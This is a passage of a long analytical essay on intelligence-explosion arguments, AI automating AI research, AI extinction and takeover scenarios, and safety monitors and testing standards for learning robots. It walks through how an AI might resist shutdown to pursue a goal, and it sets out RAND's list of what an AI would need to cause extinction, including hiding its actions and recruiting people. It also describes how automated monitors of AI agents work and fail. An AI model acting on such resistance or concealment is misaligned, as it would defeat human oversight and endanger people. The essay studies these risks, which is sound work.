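Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that artificial researchers would face the same problem. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind this growth fell by a factor of eighteen.

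His own figures show that this need not prevent an explosion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If an eighteenfold fall in productivity accompanied that growth, productivity fell roughly as the transistor count to the power of 0.19. Now suppose that the chips themselves do the research, and that research effort rises as the transistor count to the power a. Then

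r = 1 + a − 0.19

and growth is explosive if a is greater than 0.19. In other words, a tenfold increase in transistors would have to raise research effort by more than about 56%. Good ideas became harder to find throughout this period, but slowly enough that a modest feedback from chips to research would have outweighed it. The calculation assumes that research is all thought, with no waiting for factories or experiments.

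That assumption brings in bottlenecks, which I think are Thorstad's strongest point. If a process has a part p that becomes s times faster while the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Making nine-tenths of the work infinitely fast therefore makes the whole only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, manufacturing plants and power supplies, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. A defender can answer that software improvements need no new mines and that researchers usually start working on a bottleneck once they find it, but these factors delay the limit without removing it.

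Physical limits are less decisive. Thorstad notes that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, that dense circuits overheat, and that chip plants cost billions. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a ceiling but sees little reason to think human intelligence is near it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level thought at that power.

Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. But the chess evidence depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed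 opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest a measure that shows exponential gains, and the odds of winning at chess are one such measure, though winning at chess is very different from designing machines.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence is hard to answer. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who had somewhat greater design ability than the average person and produced the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that one early success does not show that gains continue through dozens of generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but designed nothing comparable, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Thorstad finds a similar weakness in Bostrom's argument, which took the regular doubling of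 computing power as evidence that recalcitrance falls, even though the research effort behind each doubling had grown enormously.

Thorstad shows that nobody has established an r above 1, but not that r is below 1. Even an r below 1 would not refute step 4. With r at 0.5, ability in the example above still grows 36-fold in ten years, and a legislature may take much of that time to pass a single law.

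### AI research by AI

The equation assumes that machines contribute to their own improvement, and by 2026 they did. In September Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The scale, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*, was devised by the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

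Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that no standard method exists and that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess work that AI has done. A larger problem is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If work at the AL3 level also went twice as fast, the figure would be about 2.4. But the company could also delegate a quarter of its work and gain no speed, if checking the results took as long as doing the work.

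The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review of code is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Thorstad predicted this kind of bottleneck. A company can remove it by reviewing less or by having an AI do the reviewing, but either change would give up some control to speed up research.

METR, which tests how well AI systems complete long tasks, has criticised earlier evidence of this kind. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines a risk report that Anthropic issued in February, and points out that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like those the company used. The review adds that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before research becomes fully automated. An explosion could begin before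 AL5, because r depends on how much the machines contribute, not on whether people remain involved.

Public tests show rising ability but do not measure r either. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a known result is much easier than choosing a question worth asking. To estimate r, researchers would need to know the pace of progress at two levels of ability. If the pace doubled each time ability doubled, r would be 1. Neither the index nor CORE-Bench provides those measurements.

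Anthropic describes three possible futures, which The Decoder summarises as a stall, large gains in efficiency with people still setting the direction, and full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. The company thinks a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, an argument that population modellers could also have made in 1960.

Step 4 also depends on how quickly people notice that something has gone wrong. People at Anthropic can no longer watch the company's AI agents directly, and rely on automated systems to find what needs their attention. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken, and that month it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion, or one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which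 roughly 50 reached a person.

Chalmers thought that motives were the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. People might not want to build more capable machines, or might stop others from building them, and the machines themselves might decline to create successors. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then build the machines first. The debate in September 2026 was similar. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, and that President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Some developers did pause parts of their own work, so a single company can decide to stop, at least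 for a while.

### Loss of control, domination and extinction

If improvement outruns the human response, people would lose control of the machines, and what happens afterwards would depend on what the machines do. They might do very little, or they might come to run human affairs, which is the domination that Butler expected and that Eiben and colleagues list among their risks. Domination falls short of extinction, which requires the death of every human being or an end to births. It requires living people, and a competent ruler may even protect them from one another.

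Writers often group these outcomes together as "existential catastrophe". Bostrom's definition, which Thorstad quotes, covers both premature extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% may therefore think that most of that 10% comes from futures in which people are alive but powerless.

In the usual argument for such a catastrophe, as Thorstad describes it, superintelligence emerges quickly, one system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and its goals conflict with human interests. A slower emergence weakens the argument because rivals and governments have time to react. Some recent authors therefore leave out the intelligence explosion and rely on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, earning money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad answers that they still have to show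 how these abilities would destroy humanity, and that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not do so.

### Why a machine might resist or displace people

The argument from instrumental goals tries to explain why a machine that nobody designed to be hostile might still act against people. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Almost any goal gives a machine a similar reason to keep running, and most large goals give it a reason to acquire energy, money and materials.

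This reason can be very weak. Let V be the value of the coffee to the robot, q the chance that somebody switches it off, and k the cost of disabling the switch. Tampering is worthwhile only if

q × V > k

A robot that fetches one cup of coffee and rarely meets interference would gain little by killing everyone who might interfere, and doing so would take far more effort than the task justifies. The argument becomes serious when the goal has no natural end, such as making as much of something as possible, and the machine is powerful enough to overcome resistance with little effort.

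Russell's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what people value. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the robot's owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops only the harmful version, the expected value is 8. The robot therefore benefits from being correctable. The benefit disappears if the robot becomes certain that it is right, or if the owner stops the harmless version more than half the time.

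Boudry considers the argument from instrumental goals weak and speculative compared with the argument from natural selection, which has a long record of producing selfish creatures. He also thinks that much of the apparent scheming by language models in experiments is storytelling. A model that has learned from human writing will continue a story about a rogue AI in the expected way, just as it will declare its love in a romance. This is a good reason not to infer hidden desires from those experiments. It is less reassuring when a model can run programs and move money, because its actions have the same effects even if it is only playing a role.

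People could also die out through competition for shared resources, as in Moravec's story of robot industries that price humans out of food and land. This argument does not require a machine to resist being switched off or even to have a view about people.

Waste heat is one example of how such a conflict might arise. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If a machine economy started at humanity's level and doubled its energy use every year, its waste heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in little more than nine years. If the energy came from fuel or nuclear reactors, this heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 6°C, even if no machine intended it. But the calculation assumes that the economy can keep doubling, which would require factories, reactors and mines on a scale that people would certainly notice.

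Gradual displacement would also take a long time to cause extinction. If the human population shrank by 1% a year, it would take about 2,300 years to fall from eight billion people to one person. At 10% a year, it would take a little over 200. A faster decline would require something that kept killing or sterilising people in every part of the world.

### The routes that RAND examined

In 2025 RAND, an American policy research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so the hypothesis would probably be hard to refute. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate alteration of the climate.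 They tested whether extinction was possible and did not try to estimate its probability.

Nuclear war ranked as the least likely of these to kill everyone. Firing all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but it would probably leave survivors. There are too few weapons to reach everybody or contaminate all the farmland, and the smoke would be less severe than what followed the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

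Disease was a more plausible route, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be enough to rebuild the species. Communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so extinction would require something to find and kill them.

Ordinary global warming would also leave some places habitable. The researchers concluded that much stronger greenhouse gases, which industry can already make, could leave nowhere habitable. An AI would have to organise the production of several hundred million tonnes of these gases without anyone noticing and stopping it.

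According to RAND, an AI would have to do four things to carry out any of these plans. It would have to adopt the aim of causing extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human maintenance, because society would collapse before the last survivors died. Vermeer and his colleagues found that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that all would take long enough to give people a chance to respond.

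The study considers only dangers that people can already describe, and a much more capable machine might find another. Every study of this kind has this limitation, and being unable to rule out an unknown method is not evidence that one exists. RAND's requirement of a deliberate aim also excludes displacement by a growing machine economy, which could kill people as a side effect. Such an economy needs the fourth capability more than the others.

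### Machines without maintainers

Suppose that ten million AI chips are running when the last technician dies, and that a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year. The number left after t years is

10,000,000 × 0.8^t

About a million chips would remain after ten years and about 140 after fifty. To keep the number constant, the machines would have to make two million chips a year. They would also have to repair the power stations, which would probably fail long before the chips did. Machines that outlived humanity would therefore need nearly complete closure, which would include making the electronics that the designers of the lunar factory planned to ship from Earth.

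The argument from instrumental goals also implies that a machine that must survive to reach its goal has a strong reason to keep its maintainers alive until it can replace them. As Butler supposed, dominating people would serve it better than exterminating them. This protection lasts only as long as the machine depends on people, and ordinary automation reduces that dependence a little each time robots take over a job in a mine, a power station or a chip factory.

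A machine's dependence on people also protects them only if the machine must survive to achieve its goals. Chalmers mentions a "singularity bomb", an AI designed to value the destruction of the planet above all else. The prospect of running out of spare parts would not deter such a machine. A machine that reasoned poorly might also destroy the people it needs. RAND's analysis is somewhat reassuring even in these cases, because a machine that broke down early could not hunt for survivors.

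### Parasites, predators and people

Boudry argues that even AI systems that reproduced in the wild would be unlikely to exterminate humanity, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He believes that only an extremely fast takeoff could give a rogue AI a permanent victory before anyone responded.

The biology behind his comparison is sound. Suppose each person with a disease infects three others when everybody is susceptible. Once more than two-thirds of people are dead or immune, each case leads to fewer than one new case, and the epidemic dies away. Predators likewise starve when prey becomes scarce. In both cases the attacker's numbers fall as its victims' numbers fall, which gives the survivors time to recover.

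Humans have often escaped this rule. People hunted Steller's sea cow to extinction within about thirty years of its discovery by European explorers in 1741. The moas, large flightless birds, disappeared from New Zealand within roughly two centuries of the first human settlement. The moa hunters could also live on fish, seals and crops, so their own numbers did not fall when moas became rare. Even the passenger pigeon fell from billions of birds to none in about a century. A disease can also wipe out a species if it can survive in other hosts. Biologists link a fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian to the loss of some 90 species, and hardier species keep it circulating after the vulnerable ones have gone.

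Boudry acknowledges one such exception in a footnote. Human ancestors wiped out several large mammals in the late Pleistocene, which he describes as a contest between a uniquely intelligent, technological species and large, dumb animals. People worried about superintelligence have the same kind of contest in mind, with humans in the animals' place. He adds that feral AIs would have to compete with benign, domesticated ones, a protection that mammoths did not have. That would help if the defending systems were as capable as the attackers and did not share their faults. Many agents today are copies of the same few models, so thousands of defenders could have the same weakness.

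Superior intelligence is not always enough to wipe out another species, however. People have spent centuries trying to exterminate rats and have cleared them from many islands but never from a continent. Rats breed quickly, eat almost anything and live on human waste. Humans resemble rats in their wide range and varied diet, but they breed slowly, as moas did, and could not quickly replace heavy losses.

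The parasite comparison therefore holds for machines that need people to make their chips and repair their power lines, since these machines would decline if people did. Machines that could do this work themselves could survive without people, as the moa hunters survived without moa because they had other food.

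## How to control a robot that keeps learning

The practical control problem can arise with a single robot that has learned something unforeseen. Engineers have two main ways to deal with it. They can test the robot before people work beside it, and they can add a safety monitor, which is a simple, separately tested system that overrides the learned controller when the robot nears a safety limit.

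### From camera image to movement

A robot's controller is the software that controls how its motors move next. A programmer writes out the movements of a traditional factory robot. Many recent robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that these models extend networks that already handle images and text. The early RT series represented movements as tokens, the units in which a chatbot produces words. Later models such as the π series start with random numbers and refine them in several steps into a smooth movement, much as image generators produce pictures.

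Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, describes how one widely tested model, π0.5, controls an arm:

1. Two cameras photograph the scene, and the network receives both pictures along with the instruction.
2. The network works out ten commands in a row, each of which tells the robot's hand how to move next.
3. The robot carries out one command every 50 milliseconds, so the ten commands last half a second.
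4. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again.

When the robot starts the tenth command, the pictures it is based on are at least 0.45 seconds old. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 70 centimetres in that time. The network's calculation adds to the delay. On a laptop processor, each round took 343 milliseconds, which Agarwal reduced to 177.

Developers train the robot's network mainly to imitate recorded demonstrations, without writing rules about glasses, knives or people, so the way the robot moves around a glass depends on what those recordings contain. The network's settings normally stay fixed while the robot works, and the network learns more when developers retrain it and install the new version. An adaptive robot might also adjust its own settings on the job.

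### Goals that leave something out

In most tests of these models, a run succeeds if the object ends up in the right place. A robot can succeed even if its forearm knocks over a glass along the way. Eiben and colleagues feared the same kind of failure in evolving robots.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It re-examined simulated runs of 24 models on two existing sets of tasks, left unchanged, one on a tabletop (LIBERO) and the other in a kitchen. It checked eight safety limits, leaving out any that a task required the robot to break. Pressing on furniture with more than 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram object, counted as unsafe, as did moving an unrelated object by more than 5 millimetres or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees.

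Fifteen of the tabletop models succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each broke a safety limit in 18 to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen, between 38 and 56% of the successful runs were unsafe. Models that succeeded more often were also not reliably safer. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was almost 25 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but it stayed within the limits in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

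These are not injury rates. A salt shaker that slides 6 millimetres counts as a violation, and the simulated scenes contain no people. To separate small violations from large ones, Fan and colleagues also scored their depth. For a contact force F in newtons, the score is

min(1, (F − 200) / 200)

so a push of 201 newtons scores 0.005, and anything from 400 newtons upwards scores 1. The safest tabletop model averaged 0.104 over all its runs, including the 18% that were unsafe. Its unsafe runs alone therefore averaged about 0.58, more than halfway to the mark for a severe violation. But for a disturbed object that mark is only 10 millimetres, so even a severe violation may do no damage.

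*OopsieVerse* (2026) estimates damage to objects more directly, from simulated impacts, heat and spills. It also found a consistent gap between GR00T's ability to finish household tasks and its ability to finish them safely. Developers can narrow such gaps by adding the missing limits to the robot's goal, but they have to think of those limits first.

### Conditions unlike the training

A model may also fail because its surroundings differ from those in its training. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that performed well on LIBERO, changing one feature of the scene at a time. There were seven kinds of change, including moving the camera, starting the arm in a different position and altering the lighting. The results were uneven, as the success rates of four of the models, in per cent, show.

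| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 |

Rewording the instruction had a much smaller effect, apparently because the models had memorised which movement goes with which scene. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they told models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep reaching for the soup. This is worrying because an operator cannot correct such a robot by giving it a different instruction.

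Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models, several of them newer, against 22 kinds of disturbance. Each disturbance came in three strengths, on 40 tasks with five starting arrangements. That makes

22 × 3 × 40 × 5 = 13,200

disturbed runs for each model. With 200 undisturbed runs each for comparison, the total was 93,800. Success fell from between 79 and 97% in normal conditions to between 40 and 63% under disturbance. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, leaving the models on average with only a third of their normal success rate. Delaying the commands left them with a little under half. Losing some commands altogether did less harm than delaying them, in every model.

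Some failures were specific to one model or came on suddenly. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur, but only 2.2% with strong blur. Adding distracting text to the instruction reduced its success almost to zero, while several other models kept over 60%. This result qualifies the finding that OpenVLA-OFT ignores language. The model may do well without an instruction but still fail when the instruction contains something unexpected.

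The models are getting better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a more recent one, ABot-M0, succeeded in 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO runs and 80.03% of 10,030 altered ones, with no extra training on the alterations. The best of the ten models Fei and colleagues tested averaged about 73% across their seven kinds of change. The comparison is rough because the two averages weight the kinds of change differently.

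Failing a task is not always dangerous, since a robot that misses a cup may only close its hand on air. But *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that small changes to the input can alter how a robot moves even when it still completes the task. A person who has learned to stand clear of its usual path may be standing in the new one. More varied training helps, but according to *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) it does not close the gap between doing a task and doing it safely. The paper also acknowledges that simulation cannot fully reproduce real contact, slow hardware or unpredictable people.

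### Changes after release

Later learning can make a robot safer. Fan and colleagues trained the robot-control model π0.5 further on its own runs, using safety labels to mark which behaviour was better. On one group of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%.

An average of this kind can hide new faults. If the old version was unsafe in 150 of 1,000 situations and the new one is unsafe in 92, the update may have made 58 situations safe and none unsafe. Or it may have made 100 safe and 42 others unsafe, and people who worked with the old version would have no reason to be careful in those 42. The published averages do not show which of these happened.

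The same method can make a robot more dangerous if the labels reward something else, such as speed. There is little direct evidence on this, because most published tests examine a model once, with its settings fixed. A bad habit that one arm learns from its own experience endangers only the people near that arm, but a fleet update can give the habit to every robot of that type overnight.

### How much testing is enough

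Testing can show that serious failures are rare only if the test is long enough. Suppose a self-driving car has a chance p of a fatal crash in each mile, the same for every mile. The chance that it completes N miles without one is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than p, the tester wants this chance to be no more than 5%. Otherwise a car that bad could too easily have passed by luck. So

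e^(−pN) ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

In 2013, American drivers killed 32,719 people in nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate, a self-driving car would have to drive 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation for RAND in 2016, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their result. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the 275 million miles. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

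The same formula applies to robot arms. If a model completed 200 simulated runs without an unsafe act, that would show only that its failure rate is probably below 3 / 200, or 1.5%. Aviation regulators are far stricter and accept some failures no more than once in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would require 10,000 robots to work nonstop for 34 years.

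The derivation assumes that p stays the same, so every mile has to come from the same system in similar conditions. If the manufacturer updates the software every three months, the hundred cars cover only about 5.5 million miles with each version. If no one died in those miles, we could conclude only that the death rate is below about 55 per 100 million miles, 50 times the human rate.

The earlier miles still count for something, because an update usually leaves most of the behaviour alone. But they can't exclude a new fault. Let r be the old death rate, and suppose there is a 1% chance that the update made the car a thousand times as dangerous. The expected rate is then

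0.99 × r + 0.01 × 1,000 × r ≈ 11 × r

However far the old version has driven, reducing that 1% requires evidence about the update itself, such as fresh tests or a proof that the change cannot affect the brakes.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor agrees with the safety researcher Phil Koopman that the assumption that the system stays the same is normally wrong. The contributor still finds the calculation useful for exposing overconfidence, because the evidence is often inadequate even in this best case. The contributor's research group prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already have from careful design. That is more realistic, because developers know more about a car than its mileage when they put it on the road. However, an update can weaken both that earlier confidence and the evidence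 from the mileage.

### The safety monitor

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that design, testing and mathematical verification cannot guarantee that a learning machine will meet only the situations its makers anticipated. It recommends adding a safeguard that operates while the machine runs. The usual safeguard is the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, trusted controller when it becomes unsafe to continue. Engineers originally devised Simplex to test and update new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

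Hobbs and colleagues open with an example from the US Air Force. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during a hard turn in an F-16. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The main controller was a human being, but the system could save the aircraft without a theory of how he thought, because it only had to predict the aircraft's path and perform one recovery manoeuvre.

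The same independence makes monitors valuable for robots that learn. A monitor's guarantee applies to any controller, as long as the monitor's assumptions hold. Engineers therefore do not have to verify the monitor again when the learned controller changes, provided that the robot's body, brakes and safety limits stay the same.

A monitor has to act before the robot reaches the limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but no driver could save it. If the car can slow down by at most b metres per second every second, it is safe at distance d only while its speed v satisfies

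v² ≤ 2 × b × d

The monitor must therefore watch speed and braking power as well as distance.

Many robot monitors use a barrier condition, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out in general form. Let h be the safety margin, for example the gap between an arm and a glass. It is positive when the arm is safe and zero at the limit. The simplest version of the condition is

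dh/dt ≥ −a × h

In words, the margin may shrink, but each second only at a rate of a times whatever margin is left. If a is 2 per second, the arm may close a one-metre gap at up to 2 metres a second. At half a metre its limit is 1 metre a second, and at 10 centimetres it is 20 centimetres a second. Even an arm that always moves as fast as the rule allows follows

h(t) = h(0) × e^(−at)

which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If an error carries the arm past the limit, h becomes negative and the condition then requires the margin to grow, so the arm has to back away.

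The monitor applies the condition to every command. It looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the one the learned controller wanted, by minimising

|u − u_wanted|²

The monitor usually leaves the controller's commands unchanged. If the controller commands an approach to the glass at 1.5 metres a second when only 1 is allowed, the monitor reduces that speed to 1 and can leave the sideways movement as it was.

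The value of a has to suit the robot's brakes. An arm that follows the rule exactly slows down at a rate of a × v. A robot that takes 0.4 seconds to stop from 1 metre a second can slow down by at most 2.5 metres per second every second. For that robot, a can be no more than 2.5, so it has to start slowing down 40 centimetres from the glass. With a at 10, it would start only 10 centimetres away and hit the glass, because it needs 20 centimetres to stop.

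### A monitor in practice

Agarwal added a monitor of this kind to π0.5 without retraining it. At the start of each run, a vision-language model identifies the object the robot should avoid, and the system fits an egg-shaped zone around it. The barrier condition keeps the gripper, wrist and forearm out of that zone. Image tracking updates the zone to follow the object five times for every 25 commands. The barrier calculation took no more than 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases, far less than the learned model takes to run.

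In simulated tests with stationary and moving hazards, the unprotected arm touched the hazard in 65.62% of runs and the protected arm in 27.27%. The share of runs in which the arm finished its task without touching the hazard rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. On a real arm, contact fell from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16. These are large improvements, but the simulated collision rate of more than one in four would not be acceptable near people.

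Agarwal acknowledges that the mathematical guarantee does not carry over to the real system, for several reasons. The cameras only estimate the object's position. The zone updates only every quarter of a second, which hardly matters for test objects moving at 5 centimetres a second, but a walking person would cover 40 centimetres in that time. The elbow and upper arm have no protection. When the monitor can find no safe command, it lets the original one through, whereas a factory would normally want the robot to stop.

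Interventions can also disrupt the learned controller, because they put the arm in positions that its training never included. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains the controller on more varied demonstrations so that the robot can continue its task after the monitor intervenes.

### Keeping a distance in factories

Factories used simpler monitors long before vision-language-action models existed. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) covers its latest revision. A companion document, ISO/TS 15066, covers robots that share a workspace with people. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists its four methods: the robot can stop when a person enters, let the person guide it by hand, limit its own force, or keep a safe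 distance.

Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain that separate observing equipment in the work area provides the last of these. The equipment has to stop the robot while the person is still far enough away. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a simplified formula for that distance:

S = (v_r + v_h) × t_reaction + (v_r / 2 + v_h) × t_stop + margin

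Here v_r is the robot's speed and v_h the person's speed as they move towards each other. The robot continues at full speed during the reaction time and averages half that speed while it brakes. The person may keep walking at full speed the whole time. The margin allows for an outstretched arm and measurement errors.

Take a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, a robot moving at 1 metre a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and a margin of 0.2 metres. Then

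S = 2.6 × 0.1 + 2.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.84 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

The person's walking accounts for 0.8 metres of this distance. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it can stop sooner. At a quarter of the speed and a quarter of the stopping time, the distance falls to about 0.56 metres.

The formula also shows why the observing equipment should not depend on the learned controller. If the equipment had to wait 343 milliseconds for the controller's network to finish a calculation, the robot and the person would meanwhile come 0.89 metres closer, and the safe distance would grow to almost 2.2 metres.

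### Limits of monitoring

A monitor can respond only to what its sensors detect. Even a perfect barrier condition can't account for a person hidden behind a pillar. The risk is greater when the monitor and the learned controller share a camera. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one danger in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through about once in 100,000 hours. But if one dangerous command in 100 comes from a dirty lens that also makes the monitor miss the danger, one gets through about every 9,000 hours.

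Better sensing may require a learned component in the monitor as well. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people so that the robot can run faster when nobody is close. This saves time, but safety then depends partly on another network that engineers cannot fully verify.

Monitors also cover only the hazards that somebody has specified. A rule about distance won't stop a robot from pouring bleach into a cooking pot, because the robot can do so slowly and well away from people. Engineers can add a rule about bleach once they think of it, but with a learning robot they worry most about hazards they haven't thought of. For those, they still need broad testing and people who report near misses.

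Finally, a monitor needs a safe state to fall back on. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a robot arm bolted to the floor can lock its joints. But a two-legged humanoid robot has to keep running its motors to stand, so cutting the power makes it fall.

The fall itself is dangerous. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a stiff pole, its head hits the floor at about

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres a second

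It can also strike anyone within 1.7 metres, compared with 1.3 metres in the factory example. A designer could make the robot stop its arms while its legs keep balancing, or make it kneel before the power goes off. Both manoeuvres need working motors, sensors and balance software, which may be the parts that failed. They also make the backup controller much more complicated, although its simplicity was the reason for trusting it.

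### The missing humanoid standard

IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, reported that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, said that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in industry. Companies were already using self-balancing robots when the proposal appeared.

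The new standard is ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Novanta, which supplies robot components and takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication should not come before mid-2028. By June 2026, ISO had sent its members a committee draft for comment, which is still an early stage. DIN, the German standards body, lists a matching European project that began in January 2026.

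Once finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home, shop or hospital. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely controlled by a human operator. A second part, on fitting these robots into particular workplaces, is still to come.

ISO is revising ISO 13482, the twelve-year-old standard that covers home robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed text covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses but sets no numerical limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises this omission. Manufacturers will have the least guidance for homes, where they need it most because robots there meet the most varied conditions and the people with the least training.

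### If the machine works against its operator

The failures in these experiments look like mistakes. A robot that reaches for the soup when somebody asks for tomato sauce is repeating a memorised movement, and nothing suggests that it has a goal that conflicts with the request. Most of the methods described here depend in some way on the robot not working against its operator, and they would not all fail to the same extent if it did.

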